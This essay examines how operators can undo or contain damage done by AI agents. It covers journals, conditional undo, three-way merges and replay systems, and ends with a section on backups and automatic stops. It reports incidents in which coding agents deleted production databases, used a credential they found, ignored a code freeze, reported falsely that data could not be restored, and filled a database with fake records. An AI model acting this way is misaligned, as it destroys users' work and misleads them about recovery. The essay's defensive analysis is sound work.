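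A misleading report from the agent can make the wait longer. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, and told him it could not be restored. Replit's checkpoints did restore it, according to IT Brew. The recovery supports the defenders, but a user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the data by hand. Replit responded by having the agent search its documentation before answering questions about restoring data. An operator can compensate people for lost time with money or help, but neither is much use to someone who has missed a deadline.

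Physical damage is the clearest example of something a journal cannot restore. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the example of a hole drilled in a piece of metal. Suppose a warehouse robot drops a crate of glasses while moving it from shelf 4 to shelf 9. The journal lists the two shelves, and the inverse action returns the crate to shelf 4, but the glasses are still broken. If the test measures only the crate's position, this counts as an exact undo.

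The owner of the glasses can buy new ones, so compensation may be nearly complete. It is much less complete for an heirloom, and no payment restores an eye lost to a chemical splash. This could already matter for agents, because one group of calls in Anthropic's sample involved moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether such actions were real or simulated. For these jobs, an operator would do more good by spending money on barriers, slower movements and a person nearby than on a better journal.

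*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule allowing an agent to affect the outside world should also name a compensating action. It acknowledges that some effects have none, but the proposal is still useful because an operator who can't name one has identified an action that needs approval or a barrier.

### How often undo works in practice

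The closest thing to field evidence is Hapuarachchi's *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026), a study of public reports of people using recovery features in real work with 38 agent products and frameworks. Language models did most of the sorting, and Hapuarachchi checked every final label. Of the 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while 10 were unclear.

Rollback led to a full recovery in one of 15 reports. In one of the others, a user of the coding agent Kilo Code found that reverting undid the main agent's edits but not those of its helpers. Logs did better, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures. They did better because people could use them to work out what had gone wrong and repair it themselves. None of the 38 products offered a way to compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems.

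These figures don't show how often failures occur. For 98 of the 128 reports, the only evidence from users was posts on GitHub's issue pages, where people go when something breaks. Someone who rolls back a bad edit and carries on has no reason to post about it. The controlled tests don't show how often failures occur either, because Waghmare and Sufi picked situations likely to expose weaknesses and did not estimate how common they are.

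To settle the dispute, researchers would need a random sample of deployed agents' actions that somebody later wanted to reverse, including those nobody tried to reverse. For each action, they would record what the undo restored, what the affected people say they still lost, and how long the repair took. They would have to add up the losses as well as count the actions, since eight bad emails can do more harm than 992 misplaced planks. Companies that run agents already have some of this information and could collect more. Replit, for example, could ask customers who restore a checkpoint whether they still had to repair anything by hand.

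## Undoing an agent's edits without losing other people's later work

An undo can restore exactly what an agent changed and still do new damage. Suppose an agent takes 20 stone blocks from the old town wall for the market hall, and a neighbour builds a shop in the gap. A week later, the player who built the wall complains, and an administrator undoes the agent's work. The server puts the 20 blocks back, and the wall now runs through the middle of the shop.

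Software that records who changed what, and in which order, may be able to undo an agent's mistake and keep other people's later work. But some later work is possible only because of the mistake, such as a shop that a neighbour builds where an agent wrongly removed a wall. How well this kind of undo works depends on how much later work relies on the mistake, and on whether the software can detect it.

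### Checking before putting anything back

Restoring a checkpoint, the crudest method, would remove the shop along with everything else anyone built that week. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) call this kind of data loss unacceptable for legitimate users in their paper on *ANCORA*, a system for repairing web applications after an attack.

A conditional undo restores the prior value only if the current value still equals the new value recorded in the journal. Otherwise, it changes nothing and alerts a person. Suppose an agent wrongly changes the last digits of a customer's phone number from 11 to 22, and the customer later changes them to 33. Because the digits are no longer 22, the undo leaves the number alone. Hermes Agent's file fingerprints work in much the same way.

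At the shop, this rule fails if the server applies it to each block separately. The shop's walls and roof fill 11 of the 20 positions, and the server leaves those alone. The other nine are inside the room and are still air, as the agent left them, so the server fills the room with stone. The neighbour meant that space to stay empty, but leaving a block empty isn't an edit, so it doesn't appear in any journal.

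The server could instead treat the gap as one unit and restore the wall only if all 20 positions are unchanged. This would save the shop, but a single torch left in the gap would also block the repair. Larger units protect later work better but leave more of the agent's mistakes in place.

Comparing values can also miss a customer's decision to keep the agent's edit. If the customer changes the digits to 33 and then back to 22 because 22 was right, the current value matches the agent's, so the undo replaces it with the old one. Checking a version number that goes up with every edit would prevent this.

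### Merging three versions of a text

A conditional undo of a whole file fails if anyone has edited the file since the agent did. A three-way merge can often still reverse the agent's edit. It uses the text before that edit, the text just after it, and the current text. Comparing the first two gives the changes to reverse, and comparing the last two gives the later changes to keep. If the two sets of changes affect different parts of the text, the software can do both.

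Suppose an agent wrongly changes the opening day in a market notice from Saturday to Sunday. Somebody then adds a paragraph about stall prices. Undoing the agent's edit with a merge restores Saturday and keeps the new paragraph. But if somebody had changed "Sunday" to "Sunday at noon", the undo and the later edit would affect the same line. The software can't determine whether that person wanted Sunday or had believed the notice, so it should leave the line for a person to resolve.

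In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi compared these methods on small text files. They used four versions of a file, which differed only in their characters and line endings, and put each through four situations with three methods, for 48 observations in all. All four versions gave the same results:

| Situation | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
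| No later edit | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later work erased | No change; left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Later edit to the same line | Later work erased | No change; left for a person | No change; left for a person |
| Prior text could not be saved | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld | Agent's edit withheld |

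Restoring the whole file erased later work in all eight observations that included any. The conditional undo never lost later work, but it never removed the agent's mistake once somebody else had edited the file. The merge was the only method that removed the mistake and kept the later work, and it did so only when the edits were in separate paragraphs.

The same study found worse outcomes in git and SQLite. In one git test, an agent made a commit and a contributor then made another. A soft reset meant to undo the agent's commit removed the contributor's from the branch history instead, because it was the latest. The contributor's file was still on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this, but left the agent's commit in place.

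In a SQLite test, an agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state, so the undo would have passed a test that compared only the states before and after. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test should measure separately whether the mistake is gone and whether later legitimate work is still there.

A conditional undo worked well on single rows. It reversed the agent's update when the later edit was to a different row and changed nothing when the later edit was to the same row.

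Waghmare and Sufi tested only later edits that were complete before the undo began. Simultaneous edits can defeat a conditional undo, because the neighbour may put down the first plank after the software checks that the gap is empty but before it places the stone. A database can check and write in one indivisible step, but other software may have to lock the area first.

A merge can also remove a mistake and leave its consequences. If an agent enters a wrong price in the first paragraph of a report and a colleague uses it to calculate a total in the fifth, the merge corrects the price and keeps the wrong total. To catch this, the software would need a record that the total depended on the price.

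### Selective undo in group editors

Designers of group editors, programs in which several people edit one document, were working on this problem in the early 1990s. Berlage pointed out in *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (1994) that with ordinary undo, a user can't reverse an earlier command without also reversing every command after it. In a group, Ann could take back her own sentence only by first undoing whatever her colleagues had written since.

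In the same year, Prakash and Knister's *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* described a way to undo only Ann's edit, which they had built into DistEdit, a toolkit for group text editors. Their method checks whether swapping the order of Ann's edit and each later one would give the same result.

An undo has to account for later edits, because they can shift the text it needs to change. Suppose a document contains "abcd". Ann inserts an x at position 4, which gives "abcxd", and Ben then inserts a y at position 1, which gives "yabcxd". Simply running the inverse of Ann's edit would delete the character at position 4, which is now the c. The undo has to delete the character at position 5 instead, because Ben's insertion moved Ann's x there.

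In general, suppose edit A came first, followed by B and C. If A and B are independent, the software can work out adjusted versions, B′ and A′, such that

A then B gives the same result as B′ then A′.

B′ is the edit that the second user would have made if A had never happened. The software then swaps A′ with C in the same way, which gives the sequence B′, C′, A″. The unwanted edit is now last, so the software can safely run its inverse. This leaves B′ followed by C′, which produces the document as it would have been without A.

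If A and B conflict, the software does not undo A until somebody has undone B. Prakash and Knister illustrate the reason with a circle of radius 6. One user doubles the radius to 12, and another then sets it to 4. Some earlier designs would undo the doubling by halving the current radius, which gives 2, a size the circle has never had. Under Prakash and Knister's rules, the two edits conflict because they concern the same circle, so the software blocks the undo. Changes to an airline seat count are easier to undo because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order.

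The designer of each application has to define what counts as a conflict. If one person rewrites the abstract of a paper, and another reads it and then changes a later section, the two edits don't overlap, but the second may depend on the first. Prakash and Knister's experience with DistEdit supported the permissive principle that software shouldn't refuse an undo that the user could carry out by ordinary editing. This suits colleagues who can talk to each other better than it suits an agent's edits, because the person undoing an agent's edits may not know who has relied on them, and a refusal at least makes that person check.

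### Replaying what people did

Software can also restore the state from before a mistake, remove the mistake, and repeat everything that people did afterwards. Brown and Patterson's email server worked this way. It recorded users' requests, such as "delete this message", rather than the resulting contents of the disk, so a replay repeated those requests on the repaired server without bringing back the damage.

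Some of those requests may have depended on the mistake. Suppose a user deleted a message after reading it, and the repair changes what the message says. The user might now want to keep it, so the server cancels the deletion and tells the user. It does this mainly for actions that destroy or overwrite something, because the user can easily repeat a deletion but may be unable to reverse one.

In Brown and Patterson's tests with 10,000 simulated users, rewinding the mail server took just under ten minutes. An irreversible rewind would have taken about eight seconds, but they chose the slower method so that an administrator could undo the undo, a sensible precaution when other people's work is at stake. The server then replayed users' actions at 8.8 a second; they had originally arrived at up to 6.7 a second. At these rates, replaying eight hours of the busiest traffic would take about six hours,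 during which users could read their mail but not reorganise it.

### Replaying only what depended on the mistake

Most work done after a mistake is unrelated to it, so replaying all of it wastes time. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, which repairs a Linux computer after a break-in. Retro records which programs read and changed which files. After an administrator identifies the attacker's first action, Retro restores the files that action changed and reruns the programs that had used them. If any files come out differently, it also reruns the programs that had used those files.

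It is hard to tell which later work depended on the attack. Suppose an attacker adds an account to the file that lists all users. Everybody who logs in afterwards reads that file, so a simple rule would treat all their work as affected. An earlier system called Taser used such rules and could wrongly roll back hundreds or thousands of files. Retro checks whether the repair changes the information a program receives. If Alice's login used only her own entry, and the repair left that entry unchanged, Retro doesn't rerun her session.

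Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks, and it repaired all ten. Six repairs needed no human help. In two others, the administrator had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the last two, somebody had to redo some work by hand. In one of those last two, the attacker had replaced the login program, so every later session depended on the attack. They admitted that redoing each session would be impractical on a real system.

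Retro's record-keeping made programs take 35% to 127% longer on a single processor core and produced between 4 and 150 gigabytes of logs a day. When the disk fills up, Retro deletes the oldest logs.

Chandra, Kim and colleagues extended the idea to websites in *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications* (2011), which describes a system called Warp. They tested it on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, so their results come closest to the case of an agent editing a shared site. Warp also records what people type and click in their browsers. If a user edited a page after an attack altered it, Warp can open the repaired page in a copy of the user's browser and repeat the typing there.

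With 100 simulated users, Warp repaired five kinds of attack and one administrator's mistake, in which a user received permission to edit pages that should have been closed to them. In four of the six cases, nobody had to answer any questions. In the other two, Warp needed decisions from three users and one user. The repair times varied much more:

| What went wrong | Page visits replayed | Server time for the original work | Repair time |
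|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator gave a user too much access | 13 of 1,000 | 177 s | 11 s |
| Malicious script, affecting people near the end | 14 of 1,011 | 180 s | 18 s |
| The same script, affecting people at the start | 14 of 1,011 | 178 s | 67 s |
| Visitors tricked into clicking on a hidden copy of the wiki | 1,011 of 1,011 | 174 s | 1,752 s |

When only a few visits depended on the mistake, the repair was fast. It stayed fairly fast on a larger site with 5,000 users, where Warp repaired the administrator's mistake in 42 seconds. The two runs with the malicious script show that delaying a repair can make it slower. Warp replayed the same number of page visits in both, but when the script ran early, Warp had to recheck many more of the database requests that followed, and the repair took almost four times as long.

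When Warp had to replay everything, the repair took ten times as long as the original work, so repairing one day of activity on a busy server would take ten days. Chandra and colleagues expected a faster programming language to help a lot, and computers have improved since 2011, but any system that replays everything will take longer to make repairs as the history grows. Keeping the records also reduced the number of pages the server could deliver by 24% to 27%.

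Warp could keep serving users during repairs, although it handled 24% to 30% fewer page visits per second than it otherwise would have. This goes further than the November 2026 tests, in which nobody edited anything during an undo. But Warp's main recovery trials had only one attacker and three victims, so few people had built on the damage.

In a smaller experiment, eight users each edited a page that malicious code had already changed. When the code had only added text at the end, Warp removed the addition and kept all eight users' edits without asking anybody. But Warp had to ask all eight when the code had overwritten the whole page, because they had edited the attacker's text, which was no longer there on the restored page.

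### Work that exists because of the mistake

The shop in the gap is like those eight edits. If the server restores the wall and replays the neighbour's actions, the first plank can't be placed because stone already fills its position. Retro and Warp aim for the state that would exist if the mistake had never happened and everybody's legitimate actions had, but no such state exists here.

Warp's handling of conflicts is a good model for this case. When Warp can't repeat a user's action, it saves the conflict until that user next logs in, then shows them the original page, the repaired page and the action. The user then decides what to do instead. A Minecraft server could similarly leave the gap as it is and show the neighbour and the wall's owner where the wall and the shop overlap.

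They might agree to keep the shop and have the agent build a new stretch of wall around it as compensation. Or they might disagree, since the owner lost a wall through no fault of their own and the neighbour built in good faith. With better records, an administrator would know who did what, but would still have to decide whose claim should win.

Replay becomes harder when other agents have built on the mistake, because a language model, unlike a recorded click, may choose different steps when it runs again. The software can repeat those agents' recorded edits, some of which may no longer make sense, or let the agents redo the job and accept a different result. If an agent's first version was good and people have used it, redoing the job loses more of their work.

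Later work can also depend on an edit made in another system, as when a delivery company receives a wrong address from a customer database. Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, in *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, describe Aire, a system that passes repairs along such chains even when some servers are temporarily unavailable. Every organisation in the chain has to take part, because the repair stops at the first one that doesn't keep the necessary records.

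### Removing an agent's edits without reading them

All these methods try to save as much later work as possible. Wikipedia's editors sometimes don't, because they lack the time to check each edit. Under a 2026 guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, they can revert a series of somebody's edits without reviewing each one, and propose deleting articles to which that person was the only significant contributor.

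The guideline sets three conditions:

- The person who added the content is blocked for using AI, is inactive, or has admitted using AI and agreed to the clean-up. Failing these, editors must have reached a consensus on one of Wikipedia's noticeboards that removal is appropriate.
- If a block is still in force, the person has had time to appeal, usually about a week, and no appeal or discussion is under way.
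- The edits match, in timing and pattern, others that editors have judged very likely to be AI-generated.

The last condition keeps editors from removing everything a person ever wrote. If someone joined Wikipedia in 2015 and started using a language model in 2025, their edits from the ten years before that should stay.

The editor who removes the content should link to the discussion that justifies the removal and invite others to reinstate anything good. Anyone can reinstate text, but they must first check it and its sources, fix any problems and take responsibility for the result. Other editors have five days to object to a proposed deletion. An uninvolved administrator then checks the conditions before deleting the article. Any editor can still ask for the article back after that.

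This makes sense when most of the edits are bad. Suppose reviewing an edit takes c minutes, writing a good one again takes v minutes, and a share g of the edits are good. Removing everything unread costs an average of g·v minutes per edit in lost work, so it is cheaper than reviewing when

g·v < c

If reviewing an edit takes ten minutes and rewriting a good one takes 20, reviewing every edit and removing them all without review take the same time when half the edits are good. If 30% are good, removal loses an average of six minutes of work per edit and saves ten minutes of review. If 70% are good, it loses 14 minutes, and reviewing would be better. The formula leaves out the harm to readers while bad edits wait for review, which favours removal, and the discouragement of people who see good work disappear, which counts against it.

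The invitation to reinstate reduces the loss only if somebody accepts it. Somebody probably will if thousands of people read the article, but a correct and well-sourced paragraph in an obscure article may stay out for years because nobody who cares about it noticed the removal. Editors could measure this loss by reviewing a random sample of the removed edits, which would also give them an estimate of g for the next clean-up.

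The guideline protects other people's later work unevenly. An article with a second significant contributor doesn't qualify for the special deletion process, so that person's work isn't put at risk just because an agent such as TomWikiAssist started the page. The guideline has no similar condition for reverting edits to existing articles. If someone has corrected a date in an agent's paragraph, an editor who removes the paragraph also removes the correction. That loss is small, because the correction is of little use without the paragraph, but it would be larger if someone had rewritten half of the paragraph from better sources.

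Wikipedia can use such a blunt rule because it keeps old versions of its pages, so an editor can restore a removed paragraph with little work beyond checking it. An operator should copy the rule only where removals are just as easy to reverse. On the Minecraft server, an administrator should at least save a copy of the shop before putting the wall back.

### Tests with more people and longer chains

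The existing results support the optimists when few later changes depend on the mistake, and the sceptics when many do. They don't show which situation is more common in practice, because Waghmare and Sufi used one later edit at a time, and Chandra and colleagues used simulated users whose behaviour they had chosen.

A more realistic test would let dozens of people and agents work on the same wiki or game world for several weeks. Researchers would plant mistakes and undo them after an hour, a day or a week, while everyone kept editing. Some mistakes should be easy to isolate, such as a wrong date that nobody uses. Others should spread through later work, such as a wrong price that one person copies into a budget, another uses to place an order, and an agent repeats in a summary.

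The researchers could then apply each method to a copy of the same history and record how much of the mistake remained, how much later work was lost, how many decisions people had to make and how long the repair took. They would also need to ask the participants about the results. If an undo moved a neighbour's shop ten blocks down the road, for example, only the neighbour could say whether it was still the shop they wanted.

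## Whether damage is noticed and stopped in time

The owner of the town wall took a week to complain about the gap. Undoing the damage after a week works only if the journal still goes back that far and the agent hasn't damaged the journal too. The detection delay d therefore has to be shorter than one of two periods. Somebody can interrupt a harmful action only if d < f, where f is the time the action takes to finish, and can reverse the damage only if d < k, where k is how long the last good copy of the data survives after the damage.

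In three well-known incidents with coding agents, the damage was complete before anybody reacted, so everything depended on which copies were left.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, on a volume (a virtual disk). On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of its system.

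In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, says the agent found that some login details didn't match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and within nine seconds the production database and the backups stored on it were gone.

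When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this explanation. An explanation that a model writes after an error may not describe what caused it. The request itself is better established because Railway confirmed it.

Crane noticed the deletion quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

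On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab's post for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer got everything back. Crane wrote that the backups had disappeared with the volume, and cited a warning to that effect in Railway's documentation. But Abdelwahab writes that they only looked unavailable to the user, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" of all customers' data at another site. The post doesn't specify which copy Railway used, but the agent's request evidently couldn't delete at least one of them.

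The recovery didn't make up for the lost weekend. By then, the rental firms had presumably also entered new bookings in the three-month-old copy, and somebody would have had to merge those bookings with the recovered data.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds and says this one had the widest scope available, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

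Railway's most useful change was to give customers 48 hours to cancel a volume deletion requested by a program. Such requests used to take effect at once, while deletions made through the website already had the 48-hour delay. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so the new rule would have left him almost two days to cancel.

### Replit

The data that Replit's agent deleted in July 2025 was easier to recover. Jason Lemkin had been using the agent to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software founders. According to SaaStr, the app's development and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin hadn't realised. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands anyway and deleted records of 1,206 executives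 and at least 1,196 companies.

Lemkin seems to have discovered this when he started his next session. The agent claimed that the data could not be restored, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said a rollback included database changes. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and on 19 July, a day after he posted about the deletion, he wrote that it had worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reproduces his posts.

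The checkpoints survived because the agent's commands reached only the database, not the platform's saved copies of it. Lemkin could have lost the data as well as time by believing the agent's false report, because those copies might have expired before he tried them. After an incident, people should get recovery information from the platform's documentation or staff instead of the agent that caused the damage.

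Replit's chief executive promised to separate development from production databases, according to Fortune (2025). Replit now states in its documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and can inspect it only through a read-only copy. But if the agent removes a column from the development database, that change carries over to production the next time the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning.

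### 48,218 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted most of a working project. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer wanted to update a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing repairs. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that this was the last of eleven jobs, the first ten had gone well, and the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone.

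The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project. The script had already finished when the agent told the developer, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

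The project's git history was in a folder inside the project, and the script damaged that too. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no current copy elsewhere.

The script deleted about 468 live files a second, too fast for anyone to intervene. At twenty files a minute, the norm for Wikipedia's bots, deleting the same files would have taken 40 hours, and a developer who checked after half an hour would have lost at most a few hundred. The limit would have had to count files rather than commands, because a single script made all the deletions. The limit would also have stretched the intended deletion of the old mirror to about six hours.

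The table shows which safeguards would probably have prevented or reversed the loss in each case.

| Safeguard | PocketOS | Replit | 48,218 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the test copy only | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the check follows junctions |
| Limit on commands per minute | No | Probably not | No |
| Limit on the amount deleted | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Approval enforced outside the agent | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
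| 48-hour delay before deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current copy out of the agent's reach | Yes, and it saved the data | Yes, and it saved the data | Yes, but there was none |

An approval prompt probably would not have prevented the damage in the last case, because the agent would have asked to delete the old mirror, and the developer wanted it deleted. The prompt would have helped only if it had listed the real locations of the files. Instructions failed in all three cases. Cursor's agent had a rule against destructive commands, Lemkin had repeated his warnings, and the third developer had put the live files off limits.

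### Keeping copies out of the agent's reach

An agent that can delete the data should not be able to delete the means of restoring it. The journal and the backups therefore have to be out of reach of any password, key or token the agent has or might find. PocketOS had not given its agent a token for deleting volumes, but there was one in a file the agent could read. An operator can check for this by logging in to the agent's computer under the agent's account, searching for credentials, and listing everything the agent could delete with them.

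By this standard, the git history in the third incident was a poor backup because it was in the same folder as the files it protected. The shadow repositories that coding tools keep have the same weakness if they are on the agent's computer and the agent's account can delete them. Ferreira reports in Tom's Hardware that Claude Code deleted another developer's database along with its snapshots.

A journal needs an append-only log, which the agent's account can add entries to but can't change or delete entries from. The log should be on another machine, under another account. The software that carries out the edit should read the prior value itself, since the agent may get it wrong.

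To make tampering detectable, each log entry can include a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If somebody alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Removing the newest entries leaves no mismatch, so the operator should regularly copy the latest fingerprint somewhere else. Fingerprints can't restore altered or deleted entries.

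Backups are safer when the backup server starts the copying, by logging in to the agent's computer with read-only permission. If the agent's computer sends the copy every night instead, it needs a key for the backup server, and the agent may find that key. The server should keep several nights' copies, because if it keeps only one, the next backup after a project is damaged will replace the good copy with the damaged one. A live duplicate of a database is no substitute for these copies, since it repeats a deletion within moments.

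An operator also needs to practise restoring the data. A useful rehearsal assumes that the agent has deleted everything it can reach, and rebuilds the system on an empty machine from whatever is left. If PocketOS had tested its backups by restoring last night's, the test would probably have succeeded without revealing that the backup was on the same volume as the live data. A rehearsal without that volume would have left PocketOS with the three-month-old copy, and would have shown how long customers at the counter would have to wait for a restore.

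The rehearsal should use disposable data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes what can happen otherwise.

### Automatic stops

People are too slow to interrupt a deletion that takes 103 seconds, but software is fast enough. An automatic stop suspends an agent's access when its actions look unusual, for example when it deletes far more than it normally does.

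The threshold is hard to set because large deletions are often legitimate. In the third incident, the agent was supposed to delete 7,332 files. A threshold of 1,000 would have interrupted the job before it had cleared the mirror. A threshold of 10,000 would have left room to clear the mirror, but the script would also have deleted at least 2,668 live files before stopping, or as many as 10,000 if it had reached those first. A stop based on location is more precise. If the agent declares beforehand that it will delete files only in the mirror, the software can stop the script at the first file whose real location is outside it.

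The system also has to check the limit before each deletion. The script deleted about 539 files a second in all, so a monitor that read the log every ten seconds could let through nearly 5,400 more deletions after the limit was reached. Such a monitor would not have helped at PocketOS, where there was only one unusual deletion. Railway would have had to check how much the request would delete before carrying it out.

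Slower deletions leave more time to notice and stop them. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, quotes the agent as admitting that a command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had deleted a web app's source code. If that is right, stopping the command after the first few hundred files might have saved most of the week's work. But the figure comes from the agent, and the command may have done all its damage early and then hung.

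When a stop triggers, the agent should lose its ability to make changes until a person restores it. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to repair it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports a case in which the agent, trying to undo an earlier error, mistook the user's home directory for a temporary copy and wiped it. A suspended agent can still explain what it did and suggest a repair, which a person can compare with the log. The stop should also pause routine deletion of old log entries and backups, so that nothing useful expires while people investigate.

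### Slow damage and logs that expire

People notice a missing database within minutes. A plausible but wrong address in a customer record is much harder to notice, and a deletion counter won't detect it. Before Lemkin lost his database, he had complained that Replit's agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and he later described a database of 4,000 records full of fictional people. Such records can look normal until someone tries to phone the people listed in them.

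An undo log can reverse slow damage only if someone notices the damage before the log is deleted. Railway keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours and Replit keeps a removed database for seven days. Both periods are long enough to notice a loss that stops a business, but far too short to notice a wrong address that surfaces when a letter comes back undelivered. Backups don't help for long either, because each new one includes the wrong address and the operator eventually deletes the last one with the right address.

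Suppose an agent makes r bad edits a day, nobody notices for d days, and the log goes back k days. If d is greater than k, the prior values of

r·(d − k)

edits have expired. An agent that spoils one address a day for 90 days, with a 30-day log, leaves 60 addresses that nobody can restore from the log. It has done less damage than the script did in one second, but more of it may be permanent.

An operator can estimate how far back the undo log should go. Say the agent makes 20 edits a day, one in 20 is wrong, and a reviewer checks two at random every day. On average, the reviewer sees the first bad edit after ten days, but the wait can be much longer. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer has to check 59 edits, which takes about 30 days (0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05). If the reviewer recognises only half of the bad edits, which is realistic when they look plausible,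 it takes about 60 days. The log has to cover this whole period, since the errors began on the first day.

Privacy is a better reason than storage to keep a log of ordinary edits short. The log holds people's old addresses and deleted messages, which a company may have promised to erase. Storage is seldom a problem, since an agent making twenty edits a minute around the clock produces about 2 gigabytes a year if each entry takes 200 bytes. An operator should also limit the log by age. WorldEdit limits its history by number of entries, which would let a busy agent push its own early mistakes out of the log.

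### Incidents that nobody reports

The press reports incidents because they are dramatic, so its coverage can't show how often safeguards work. The accounts also vary in quality. The PocketOS incident is well documented because the customer and the hosting company both described it and agree on the main events. The reported loss of 48,218 files comes from a single Reddit post that has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of it.

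Collections of incidents can repeat these faults. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" in its summary, although Railway recovered the data. A count of permanent losses based on such summaries would be too high.

Reported incidents make safeguards look less effective than they are, because nobody counts the disasters that safeguards prevent. They also make detection look more reliable than it is, because an error nobody has noticed, such as a wrong address, can't be reported. The incidents are good evidence that an agent can destroy a company's data faster than a person can react, and that a copy the agent can't reach can save the data, but they are poor evidence of how often either happens.

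Hosting companies could supply much of the missing data. Railway delays deletions for 48 hours, so it has a record of every deletion that a customer cancels. It could publish how many deletions came from agents, how many of those deletions were cancelled, and how long customers took to cancel them. If nearly all cancellations came within the first few hours, 48 hours would be ample, but if many came near the end, other customers were probably missing the deadline.

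For slow damage, researchers need an estimate of the errors nobody found. To get one, two people could separately review the same set of an agent's edits. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found a third of the first one's errors. If they also found about a third of all the errors, there are about 60 in total. The reviewers found 40 between them, so about 20 remain. The true number is probably higher, because an error convincing enough to get past one reviewer is likely to get past the other. Repeating the exercise on edits from a week, a month and a year ago would show how many errors remain after the undo log no longer covers them.
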